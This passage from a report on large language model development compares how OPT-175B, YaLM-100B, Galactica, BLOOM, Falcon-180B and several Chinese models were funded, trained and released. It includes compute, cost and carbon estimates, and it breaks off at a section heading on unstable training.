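Later teams lost much less time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times during one period of training on about 16,000 GPUs, because software handled the other failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) puts useful training time at 95 to 97 per cent for a run on 32,000 GPUs. Meta's difficulties in 2021 therefore had a lot to do with inexperience and immature tools. Any other organisation training its first model of this size at the time would have faced the same handicap, probably with less money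 to absorb the delays.

### What the logbook added

Meta published 114 pages of the notes its engineers kept while taking turns monitoring the training run. The engineers recorded crashes and reboots as they happened, and what they tried next. Research papers normally describe only the final settings and the run that worked, so a reader could easily conclude that anyone with 1,000 GPUs and the right settings would have a finished model in 34 days.

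The notes also show how much human attention the run needed, which training compute does not measure. Someone had to decide whether a rise in the loss was harmless or serious enough to justify throwing away hours of work. Zhang and colleagues gave this "human overhead" as one of their reasons for publishing. They also wanted to show how much an estimate of carbon emissions can fall short if it assumes that nothing goes wrong.

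Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that as far as he knew the release of the logbook was unprecedented, though he thought a model available only on request and for non-commercial use "falls short of truly open". Sameer Singh, who works on language models at UC Irvine, thought the notes might be more useful to researchers than the model itself, according to the university's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*. He hoped such openness would become normal, but it did not. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, still cites Meta's logbook as an example of something developers rarely do.

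The logbook is much better evidence of what the team tried than of what worked. To find out whether a change had stopped a divergence, the engineers would have had to repeat that part of the run without it, and they did not have the computing time. Zhang admitted in the summary of a later talk that the experiments would look "rather haphazard" for this reason (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). According to Teague's notes, the team had no formal procedure and settled most decisions by debate. Another group could learn from the logbook which problems to expect and how to recognise them, but could not follow it as a set of instructions.

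### Yandex and YaLM-100B

Yandex released YaLM-100B on 23 June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to The Hindu's *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*, the company had just reported a first-quarter loss and warned that sanctions might harm it, and its chief executive and deputy chief executive had both left. Yandex said it hoped to "give impetus" to the development of text-generating networks, and did not mention these difficulties in its reasons for the release.

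Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* quotes Yandex's fuller argument for releasing its model. Yandex said that only major companies had the technology, because training such a model took millions of dollars, specialists and years of development. It feared that progress would slow if researchers elsewhere could not work on the technology. Meta made a similar case, but Yandex put more emphasis on advancing the technology than on studying its faults. Yandex also gave more open access than Meta, since anyone could download the weights and the licence allowed commercial use.

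Yandex seems to have been competing with Meta when it released YaLM-100B. The day before, Meta had released the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT and called it the largest unrestricted open-source model to date. Yandex described YaLM-100B as larger than any other "GPT-like" model openly available for commercial use. The qualification "GPT-like" mattered because Google had just made the far larger but very different Switch-C available. The release may also have been a response to Yandex's troubles, perhaps an attempt to keep its standing among foreign researchers, but there is no direct evidence for this.

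Yandex trained YaLM 100B on 300 billion tokens over about 65 days, using 800 A100 GPUs (Khrushchev, Vasilev et al., 2022). The training text was 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian, and some parts were used up to three times. About three quarters of the text was Russian, much of it from web pages that Yandex had already collected for its search engine.

The table uses published figures to make a rough comparison with OPT-175B. It estimates training compute as 6ND for both models, which leaves out any recomputation, and it counts only the twelfth run for OPT-175B.

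| | OPT-175B | YaLM-100B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 100 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 300 | 300 |
| Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| A100 GPUs | 992 | 800 |
| Duration (days) | 56 | about 65 |
| GPU-days | 55,600 | 52,000 |
| Average per GPU (trillion FLOP per second) | 66 | 40 |

YaLM-100B took 57 per cent as much compute as OPT-175B but about 94 per cent as many GPU-days. Yandex therefore got only about three fifths as much useful computation from each GPU per day, even counting the time Meta lost to interruptions. Yandex did not say how much of the 65 days it lost to failures. The software may also have slowed training. According to the *YaLM 100B* repository, the code builds on a Microsoft example that combines Megatron-LM with ZeRO, the memory-saving method that was slow on large clusters in Nvidia's tests when used without the other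 techniques. It is unclear whether Yandex trained the model in a similarly slow arrangement.

Along with the weights, Yandex published charts of how the learning rate and other measurements changed during training, including some internal gauges that the team called "thermometers". Another team could use the charts to compare its own run with a successful one, step by step, but they were less helpful for learning about failed attempts, which Meta's engineers had described at length. The *YaLM 100B* model card also directs readers to articles in English and Russian on speeding up and stabilising training.

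### Galactica

Zhang and colleagues had criticised the usual practice of training models on as much text as possible with little selection. Another team at Meta selected the text more carefully for Galactica, a model of 120 billion parameters released in November 2022. The team assembled a collection of 106 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and databases of proteins and chemical compounds. Galactica was trained on 450 billion tokens, or a little over four passes through the collection. By the 6ND formula, this took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than for GPT-3.

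Meta also opened a public website where anyone could try Galactica, which it had not done for OPT-175B. It presented the model as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write scientific articles. The demo opened on 15 November, and Meta took it down two days later.

Galactica produced false statements in the style of a scientific paper. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew and found the answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone. Other users got it to write encyclopedia entries on absurd topics, such as the history of bears in space. It also made up papers and attributed some of them to real scientists. Inquirer Technology's *Meta heats up Big Tech's AI arms race with new language model* also gives these false but authoritative-sounding answers as the reason Meta took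 the demo down.

The developers replied that they were pausing the demo in response to feedback and that researchers could still use the models. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing Galactica, and asked whether the critics were happy.

LeCun had a point about the bears, since users who ask for nonsense should expect to get it, and the website had warned that the model could make things up. But Black had asked about his own field, as Meta had invited scientists to do. A reader who knew less about the subject could not easily have spotted the errors, and they are even harder to spot in text that reads like a journal article.

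Withdrawing the demo did not withdraw the model. Meta had already made the weights available for download, and it left them up.

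## Models paid for by the French and Abu Dhabi governments

Governments paid for BLOOM and Falcon-180B, while Meta and Yandex paid for their own models. France lent the international research project behind BLOOM part of a supercomputer it already owned. Abu Dhabi funded the research institute that developed Falcon-180B, and the institute rented its processors from Amazon.

### Five million hours on Jean Zay

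BLOOM grew out of conversations in early 2021 between Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the public company that provides French researchers with supercomputers, and IDRIS runs one of them, Jean Zay, for the national research organisation CNRS. French laboratories, start-ups and larger companies soon joined, according to BigScience's own history, and in February 2021 the group applied for 5 million hours of processor time. It organised the project as a year-long research workshop and opened it to people from other countries.

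*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) gives reasons much like Meta's. Most researchers could not afford to help develop large models, so a few companies made choices that affected everyone else, and most of the models were trained mainly on English text. The paper adds that when BigScience began, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing such models.

Five million hours is equivalent to about 570 GPUs running continuously for a year. ActuIA, a French trade publication, described this as a quarter of Jean Zay's capacity. The organisers valued the grant at about €3 million, or 60 cents an hour if the estimate covers all the hours. The grant covered only computing. Participants worked on their own time or their employers', so €3 million is well below the full cost of BLOOM.

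When it announced the model, GENCI wrongly attributed all 5 million hours to training BLOOM. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, counted 3.46 million GPU-hours for everything that BigScience ran on Jean Zay, of which the final run took only 1.08 million. Smaller models, experiments and tests took the rest. Many of those hours were on older, weaker chips, but the final run still used only 37 per cent of the total electricity.

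The state also expanded the machine during the project. At the start of 2022, the research ministry, CNRS and GENCI added 416 Nvidia A100 GPUs to Jean Zay. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 of them, in 48 servers of eight, and held the other 32, in four servers, in reserve. France therefore gave one project the entire extension for almost four months, on a machine that served more than 1,000 research projects. In the French press release, CNRS (2022) quotes GENCI's head, Philippe Lavocat, calling the extension decisive.

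He was probably right. BigScience had tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay's older V100 GPUs, but the training diverged beyond recovery. Le Scao and colleagues suspected the FP16 number format, which also caused trouble for Meta. The A100s could use bfloat16 instead, and the problem went away. By then the 104-billion-parameter experiments had used 267 megawatt-hours of electricity, more than 60% of what the final run used.

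### Who took part

Press accounts in 2022 described BLOOM as the work of over 1,000 researchers from 70 countries. But Le Scao and colleagues report that over 1,200 people registered and got access to the project's communication channels, that 38 countries were represented, and that hundreds of people contributed directly to the project's releases.

The figures "over 1,000" and "over 1,200" are easy to reconcile, because both seem to count people who registered. GENCI's *Bloom* (2022) describes the 1,200 as researchers whom the project "brought together", which suggests that everyone who registered took part. The country counts are harder to reconcile. A membership list would not normally shrink from 70 countries to 38, so the two figures probably count different things, perhaps nationality and place of work. The figures in the paper are safer to use, because the paper explains what the 1,200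 means and lists the contributors by name.

Few of the people on that list worked on the training itself. It has 28 names under engineering, including Requena and Lavallée, and 22 under architecture, with some people in both. Hundreds helped to collect text, write test questions or study legal problems, but only a small group needed to know how to keep 384 GPUs working together. In that respect BLOOM was more like Meta's project than the headcount suggests.

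The participants formed 30 working groups, each with chairs who organised the work on one aspect of the project. BigScience encouraged people to join several groups so that information would spread. The participants jointly wrote an ethical charter that committed them to inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility. These broad values affected the choice of training text.

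### Choosing the text by hand

The groups called their training text ROOTS. It combined 498 datasets, 1.61 terabytes in all, in 46 natural and 13 programming languages.

BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help with each. On the advice of language communities, it then expanded its selection from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they chose the sources and guided the processing. This rule was meant to prevent a known problem with automatic collection, in which software mislabels text in a language that nobody on the team can read.

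Participants found 252 sources, many of them at events run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. Software then removed spam and other text that was not "written by humans for humans", using thresholds that fluent speakers set for each language. The hand-picked sources did not supply enough text, so 38 per cent of ROOTS came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages.

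The amount of text in ROOTS varied greatly by language. English made up 30 per cent and French 13 per cent, while all the Niger-Congo languages together made up 0.025 per cent, or about 0.4 gigabytes. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short novel. A model can learn very little of a language from that, so the count of 46 languages reflects whom BigScience invited more than what BLOOM could do.

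The project also planned to set up an international organisation through which the owners of text could control its use, but ran out of time before training began. Researchers could download 223 of the 498 datasets directly. They had to apply for the others because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original holders.

### Choosing the design by experiment

BigScience chose the model's design by training and comparing smaller models. It used models of 6.7 billion parameters to decide what task to train on, and models of 1.3 billion for most other choices. It tested them without fine-tuning, because most users would find it too cumbersome to fine-tune the finished model. Models that continue a text, as GPT-3 does, scored best right after training.

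Mixtures of experts were excluded from consideration before any experiments began because no widely used software could train them at scale on GPUs.

One change from GPT-3's design concerned word order. A network of this kind needs some way of telling how far apart two tokens are. The usual method adds numbers for each token's position to the input. BigScience chose ALiBi, which instead lowers the score that the model gives to a pair of tokens when it compares them:

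score = match between the tokens − m × distance

Each of BLOOM's 112 attention heads has its own m. For head i, it is 2^(−8i/112), which gives 1/2 for head 14 and 1/256 for head 112. Head 14 therefore attends mostly to nearby words, while head 112 can attend to the whole passage. In the experiments, this gave smoother training and better results than the alternatives.

As a precaution, BigScience also rescaled the numbers for each token before BLOOM's first layer. This step had made the 104-billion-parameter model more stable, although it made small models somewhat worse at new tasks. But the tests at 104 billion parameters had used FP16, and Le Scao and colleagues later acknowledged that bfloat16 might have been enough on its own. Like Meta's engineers, they could not afford to train the model twice to find out.

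Using so many languages also required a new tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. OPT-175B and GPT-3 used one built for English, which breaks words in other languages into many small pieces. BigScience built one with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, about five times as many as the English one. BigScience wanted it to use at most 10 per cent more tokens per word than a tokeniser made for a single language. It met this target for French, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, but narrowly missed it for Arabic, which needed 13 per cent more.

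### The training run

Training began on 11 March 2022 and lasted 118 days. The run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours, equal to 117.5 days on 384 GPUs, so the processors were rarely idle for long. BigScience had planned a single pass through ROOTS, or 341 billion tokens. During the run, new research showed that models of this size needed far more text, and the team added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of the data. The formula 6ND gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP for all 366 billion tokens, nearly a quarter more than for GPT-3.

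BigScience gave the speed of each GPU as about 150 trillion operations per second. If this includes recomputed operations, as Meta's figure did, the work should have taken:

8 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 5.15 × 10^23 FLOP

5.15 × 10^23 ÷ (384 × 150 × 10^12) ≈ 8.9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 104 days

On that assumption, BigScience lost about an eighth of its time and Meta about two fifths. BigScience had fewer GPUs and therefore fewer failures, but it was also better prepared. Spare servers took over automatically when a GPU failed, and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused stoppages of five to ten hours. The training loss jumped only once, and the model soon recovered without intervention. A publicly funded project could evidently run a training job of this size at least as smoothly as a large company if it had suitable hardware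 and could learn from Meta's experience or its own failures.

### What the carbon figures include

Developers who report a model's emissions usually count only the electricity for the final run. Luccioni and colleagues tried to include more, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) still calls their analysis the most comprehensive to date. They began with the usual calculation, using the GPUs' rated power of 400 watts and the carbon intensity of French electricity:

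1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh

433,196 kWh × 57 grams ≈ 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

They then added the other sources in turn.

| What the total includes | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the GPUs in the final run | 24.7 |
| Also idle power, networks and cooling | 39.3 |
| Also a share of manufacturing the servers and GPUs | 50.5 |
| Also BigScience's other experiments | 123.8 |

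GENCI gave BLOOM's footprint as "just 25 tonnes" in its report of an award for the project. That figure is correct for the electricity but is only a fifth of the widest total. Le Scao and colleagues give another total, 81 tonnes, because they put idle consumption at 45 tonnes instead of 14.6. The 14.6-tonne figure is better supported, since Luccioni and colleagues explain how they measured it.

Even 50.5 tonnes may be a little high. The 433 megawatt-hour figure is based on every GPU drawing its rated maximum throughout, or 154 kilowatts in all. When the team metered the cluster, training added only about 109 kilowatts to the 91 used when idle. That total of 200 kilowatts comes to 564 megawatt-hours over the whole run. Adding the idle power to the rated maximum gives a higher figure, 690 megawatt-hours, probably because some of the GPUs' power is counted twice. With the metered figure, total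 emissions including manufacturing would be about 43 tonnes.

BLOOM's emissions were low mainly because of French nuclear power. Training OPT-175B took 324 megawatt-hours, a quarter less than BLOOM's 433, but emitted about 70 tonnes because its electricity was four times as carbon-intensive. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) therefore compares models as if they had all used average American electricity, at 385 grams per kilowatt-hour. On that basis, BLOOM would have produced 167 tonnes and OPT 125. Outsiders' estimates can be far off if they don't know where a model was trained. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), for example, estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM after assuming a different location and mix of power.

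Luccioni and colleagues also ran BLOOM for 18 days on 16 GPUs in Google's cloud, where it answered about 558 requests an hour. This used 914 kilowatt-hours, about three quarters of it to keep the model in memory. At that rate, one copy would take 23 years to use as much electricity as the GPUs did in the final training run. A popular service would need many copies and would pass that total much sooner.

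### Abu Dhabi rents a cluster

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which developed Falcon-180B, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. How much Abu Dhabi spent on the model does not appear to be public. According to the data-science site KDnuggets, training took roughly 7 million GPU-hours, so each dollar in the price of a GPU-hour would have added about $7 million to the cost. Large customers negotiate their prices, and the price Amazon charged TII is unknown.

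TII started writing its software in August 2022 and began training the Falcon models that December. Amazon billed by the second, which allowed TII to start small and grow. *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a post by Almazrouei and Amazon staff, mentions 384 A100s for a 40-billion-parameter model and 3,136 for its successor. The number eventually reached 4,096, about ten times as many as in Jean Zay's entire extension.

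*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) gives the training compute as 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so this is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times as much as GPT-3's. The formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, gives the same answer.

| | BLOOM | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|
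| Parameters (billions) | 176 | 180 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 366 | 3,500 |
| Tokens per parameter | 2.1 | 19.4 |
| Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| A100 GPUs | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| GPU-hours (millions) | 1.08 | about 7 |
| Average per GPU (trillion FLOP per second) | 99 | about 150 |

The models were almost the same size, but TII used nearly ten times as much text, and therefore nearly ten times as much compute. It was following the research that had come too late for BigScience to use. TII also got 50% more computation out of each GPU, partly because it used a newer way of computing attention that needs much less memory, which left room to store most intermediate results instead of recalculating them.

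Memory mattered because TII had chosen the cheaper A100s, with 40 gigabytes instead of BLOOM's 80. Its training method needed 20 bytes per parameter, or 3,600 gigabytes for one copy of the model. Each copy occupied 64 GPUs, so each GPU would have had to hold 56 gigabytes. TII used a version of ZeRO, the memory-saving method, to divide 16 of the 20 bytes among the 64 copies it was training in parallel:

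4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bytes per parameter

That reduced the load to about 12 gigabytes per GPU and left room for the intermediate results.

TII rented its servers from Amazon, and the links between them had a quarter of the capacity of those in the best clusters. Amazon did not tell customers which machines were close together, so TII's software had to measure the connections and place the work accordingly. After every restart, TII received a new set of unidentified machines, so it could not keep a list of bad ones as Meta had done. Instead, it tested every GPU with a set of large multiplications before training resumed, because faulty memory usually showed up as impossible results.

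### Five trillion tokens of web pages

About 84 per cent of Falcon's training text came from the web. The rest was books, online conversations, code and technical writing. For the English web text, TII built a collection called RefinedWeb, using a very different method from BigScience's. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) states that the team deliberately avoided any labour-intensive human selection.

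They started with Common Crawl and discarded pages from a list of 4.6 million unwanted domains. They then used software to extract the main text of each remaining page and identify its language, and kept only the English pages, which left 48 per cent of the documents. Simple rules removed repetitive or machine-generated text, leaving 23 per cent, and removing duplicates left about 12 per cent. The result was still 5 trillion tokens, nearly 15 times as many as in ROOTS.

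Penedo and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters and found that those trained only on well-filtered web text did better than those trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's selected collection. In other small-scale tests for Falcon, adding selected text to the filtered web pages brought no further improvement. These results went against many developers' belief that books and other selected sources were necessary for a good model.

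This is a strong argument against choosing text by hand if the aim is a high score on English tests. But BigScience also wanted to document where its text came from, respect the wishes of owners and include languages with little text on the web, so the argument doesn't settle whether its effort was wasted. Still, the hand-picked sources held far too little text for a training run of Falcon's size, and at that scale BigScience would have had to rely on automatic filtering for nearly all its text.

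### How French and how Emirati the models were

Both governments depended on American hardware. France owned its GPUs, and other researchers could use them once BLOOM was finished. CNRS later announced another 1,456 Nvidia H100s for Jean Zay. TII rented its GPUs and had none left when the rental ended, but it could use far more of them at once. Training Falcon-180B took 7 million GPU-hours, which would have occupied BLOOM's 384 GPUs for about two years, longer than any public research centre could easily have reserved them.

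BLOOM's software was also largely American, and Nvidia and Microsoft contributed people as well as code. The 28 people on BigScience's engineering list include Deepak Narayanan and Mohammad Shoeybi, who had worked on Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and Samyam Rajbhandari and Jeff Rasley, who had helped develop Microsoft's ZeRO. TII wrote its own training software, Gigatron, but its ideas came mostly from the same published work.

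The developers of Gigatron, the software used to train Falcon, came to TII through LightOn, a Paris start-up. In December 2021 TII signed an agreement to draw on LightOn's expertise in large language models (TII, 2021). The RefinedWeb paper lists five of its nine authors at LightOn. Two of them, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, wrote Gigatron, and they carried out the training with a third, Julien Launay. Launay also led the project with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah of TII.

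Hesslow and Launay had already been major contributors to BLOOM, so Abu Dhabi was paying for the work of people who had gained some of their experience on a French public computer. Although the two models came from different organisations in different countries, they are therefore not independent evidence that the necessary skills had spread.

Neither government seems to have decided much about the model it paid for. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* describes BigScience as an initiative of Hugging Face, with French institutions in a supporting role. GENCI calls Hugging Face a French-American company. More BigScience participants came from the United States than from any other country, and the working groups made the technical choices. At TII, a team of 14 made the technical choices, and its leaders answered to a state institute with national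 ambitions. Almazrouei connected Falcon with the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy for 2031, and TII's announcement of Falcon-180B referred to the country's "dominance in AI".

Falcon's published list of training sources includes no Arabic collection, whereas BigScience trained BLOOM on 75 gigabytes of Arabic. The multilingual part of Falcon's training text was in European languages. TII had released a separate Arabic model, Noor, in 2022.

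## Chinese models and the institutions behind them

The French and Abu Dhabi governments each paid for the computing used to train one of the released models. In China, public money supported many models at once, usually through laboratories that shared processors and staff with universities and companies. Chinese developers also had a stronger reason than most to build their own models, because OpenAI did not offer its API in China and had trained GPT-3 mostly on English.

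### Shared money, processors and staff

Ding and Xiao's 26 models date from 2020 to 2022 and include image models as well as language models. The Chinese government had traditionally funded research through grants from its National Natural Science Foundation, but Ding and Xiao found that for large models it worked through three laboratories, which often paid for the models or built them themselves. The laboratories were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which dates from 2018 and which a provincial-level government sponsors; and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba co-founded in 2017.

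CPM-2 is a typical example of a model that drew on several institutions. Its developers worked at Tsinghua University and BAAI, and BAAI supplied the computing. They also thank BAAI, two internet companies (NetEase and Zhihu) and the academic search site AMiner for helping to collect Chinese text. For PanGu-α, Peng Cheng Laboratory provided the computer, Huawei the chips and software, and Peking University some of the researchers.

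Some researchers belonged to two institutions at once. *鹏程·盘古*, a Chinese-language paper on PanGu-α by Zeng, Su and colleagues, lists two of its five authors at both Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University. Jie Tang, who led the GLM-130B project, held posts at Tsinghua and BAAI, and three of the model's main developers did part of the work as interns at the start-up Zhipu AI.

These overlaps make it hard to count Chinese developers. For example, Ding and Xiao list BAAI among the developers of GLM-130B, but the model's paper names only Tsinghua and Zhipu. BAAI's only connection to the model may have been Tang's second post.

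| Model | Developers | Who supplied the computing | Processors | Weights of the version above 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-2 | Tsinghua, BAAI | BAAI | Not stated | On application |
| PanGu-α | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei, Peking University | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | Not released |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Not stated | 2,128 GPUs | Not released |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Both developers | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 | Not released |
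| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, Zhipu AI | Zhipu AI | 768 Nvidia A100 | On application |
| FLM-101B | BAAI and academic partners | Not stated | 192 Nvidia A800 | Open download |

Public laboratories did not always have enough processors. Halfway through PanGu-α's training, the team moved half of its 2,048 processors to other experiments. Companies ran short too. Alibaba planned to train its 27-billion-parameter model PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but stopped after 35 days.

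Access also varied when Ding and Xiao applied to use the models in January 2023. Inspur screened applicants for Yuan 1.0's API much as GLM-130B's developers did, while BAAI's Wu Dao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform, which offered the ERNIE series, had no comparable screening. Some Chinese researchers saw foreign restrictions on access as a strategic threat. A BAAI expert warned in an official video that limits on APIs could become a "technological blockade", and thought BAAI had a duty to release its own models.

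### How the largest models of 2021 compared with GPT-3

PanGu-α is the best evidence from this period that a team could train a very large model without Nvidia's chips or software. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, describe how they divided the work using Huawei's MindSpore software. They split the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers, cut each layer's parameters into eight slices, and trained on 16 portions of each batch of text in parallel:

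16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 processors

Nvidia's engineers had combined the same three methods in Megatron-LM. MindSpore automated much of the work. A programmer marked how to split each operation, and the software worked out what data the processors had to send each other.

But the team stopped training the model after only 40 billion tokens, according to Ding and Xiao, although it had collected about 250 billion. By the formula 6ND, 40 billion tokens take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute and half of Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-class model. Zeng, Ren and colleagues list how many times the model trained on each source of text, and those figures add up to about 318 billion tokens, which would put PanGu-α above GPT-3 in compute. However, they do not fit the percentages given for the same sources. The figure of 40 billion also agrees better with the team's description of the model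 as "still under-trained".

Peng Cheng Laboratory's accounts of what it released conflict. Gao Wen's *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System* presents the 200-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of PanGu as open in data, algorithm, model and service. But the laboratory's repository page, *PanGu-α Introduction*, has download links only for the 2.6-billion and 13-billion versions, and lists the largest version without a file. According to the page, the team would release the models gradually, and the largest took up terabytes and was laborious even for the team to run. Few outsiders could have used it, but that was also true of Switch-C, which Google did release.

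Two companies matched GPT-3's compute in 2021. The server maker Inspur trained Yuan 1.0, a dense model of 245 billion parameters. According to *Yuan 1.0* (2021), Inspur filtered 850 terabytes of raw internet data down to 5 terabytes of Chinese text and used 4,095 petaflop-days of compute, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23. Baidu's researchers estimated that ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, needed 2,048 V100s for 28 days, which Ding and Xiao convert to 3,634 petaflop-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That would mean each V100 ran more than twice as fast as OpenAI's did. Even at OpenAI's speed, the same hardware would have done 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 28 days, enough to pass Cottier's threshold.

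The compute column in Ding and Xiao's summary table understates two models. It lists ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh of the figure in their text. It lists GLM-130B with 96 GPUs and 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but the developers used 96 servers with eight GPUs each. Multiplying by eight gives 3.7 × 10^23, close to the 6ND estimate of 3.1 × 10^23. On the table's figures, Yuan 1.0 is the only dense model above 100 billion parameters that passes the threshold. With the corrections, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B pass it too. Of the three, GLM-130B is the only one whose weights outsiders could obtain.

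### How Wu Dao reached 1.75 trillion parameters

The Wu Dao model had 1.75 trillion parameters but used much less computation than a dense model of that size would. According to Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), the model's developers started with a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts.

Multiplying 4.8 billion by 480 gives 2.3 trillion, which is too many, because a mixture-of-experts model duplicates only part of each layer. All tokens share the rest. Suppose that x billion of the original parameters were in the duplicated part, and that each expert was the same size as the part it replaced. Then:

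(4.8 − x) + 480x = 1,750

x ≈ 3.6

So each expert would have about 3.6 billion parameters, and another 1.2 billion would be shared. If the router sent each token to one expert, as in CPM-2, each token would use only 4.8 billion parameters, about 1/36 as many as in GPT-3. Storing the whole model would still take about 3.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

CPM-2 grew from 11 to 198 billion parameters by adding experts, for a total of 32. Extra experts can improve a model because they can specialise in different kinds of text. But the group that built CPM-2 wrote in 2022 that such models did not perform as well as dense models of the same size, and its next large model was dense.

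### GLM-130B looks for a sponsor

The idea for GLM-130B came from a meeting at Tsinghua in December 2021. The group wanted to train a dense model in both Chinese and English and let anyone download it. It chose 130 billion parameters so that the finished model would fit on one server with eight of the cheaper A100s.

At first, no organisation was willing to pay for a project this large and then let the group give the result away. This qualifies Ding and Xiao's account of generous state support. BAAI had supplied the computing for CPM-2 only months earlier, and the project's leader had a post there, yet the group still lacked processors in March 2022.

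A small donation of GPU time allowed test runs in January. Tsinghua KEG admits that it had badly underestimated how hard it would be to go from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion. Machines failed at random, memory use rose unexpectedly, and after a crash the software could not always recover the running averages it needed to continue. Another Tsinghua group, which specialised in parallel computing, helped fix most of the bugs.

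By March the team was testing its code on whatever hardware its partners could lend. It got the training program to run on Nvidia's GPUs, Huawei's Ascend 910, and Chinese chips from Hygon and Sunway. The programmers had to adapt the code for each one because the processors perform basic operations slightly differently. The full training run used Nvidia chips, so these tests are weaker evidence of independence from Nvidia than PanGu-α is.

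Zhipu AI offered to pay for the computing on 26 April 2022. After another week of tests, training began on 6 May and reached 400 billion tokens on 3 July. The cluster had 96 servers with eight A100s each. The team could use it for 60 days and tried to train on as much text as possible in that time, without fixing the amount in advance.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in the paper *GLM-130B*, report that the GPUs did useful work at 32.5 per cent of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 101 trillion. The calculation should therefore have taken:

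6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

3.1 × 10^23 ÷ (768 × 101 × 10^12) ≈ 4.0 × 10^6 seconds, or about 47 days

The GLM-130B run lasted 58 days, so the team lost about a fifth of the time, which it attributed mostly to hardware failures. By similar estimates, Meta lost about two fifths and BigScience an eighth. GLM-130B used about as many GPU-hours as BLOOM, 1.1 million. A university group could evidently manage such a run about as well as a large company once somebody paid for the GPUs, though this one had first spent four months on failed attempts.

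Zhipu's money covered only that run. That summer the group was already looking for sponsors to train the model on ten times as much text.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

GLM-130B learned to fill in missing passages and could use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-3 learned to predict each token from the ones before it.

In the sentence "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon and returns before dark," the software might replace "the harbour" and "returns before" with a marker each. The model reads what is left, then writes the missing tokens one at a time. For "the harbour", it predicts "the" first, then uses it to help predict "harbour". It fills the gaps in random order and can see those it has already filled.

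The team trained GLM-130B to fill two kinds of gap. In 30 per cent of training passages, the software removed short pieces, averaging three tokens, which together made up 15 per cent of the text. In the other 70 per cent, it removed everything after a random point. Filling the second kind of gap is the same as continuing a text, so GLM-130B could respond to a typed request much as GPT-3 does. Switch-C and CPM-2 had also learned to fill gaps, but only short ones.

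Filling in blanks accounted for 95 per cent of the training tokens. The remaining 5 per cent came from 74 collections of tasks, such as answering questions or extracting facts, which the team had rewritten as instructions. This was meant to make the model better at new tasks, but it also makes a good score on one of those collections unreliable evidence of general ability.

### Two fixes for unstable training

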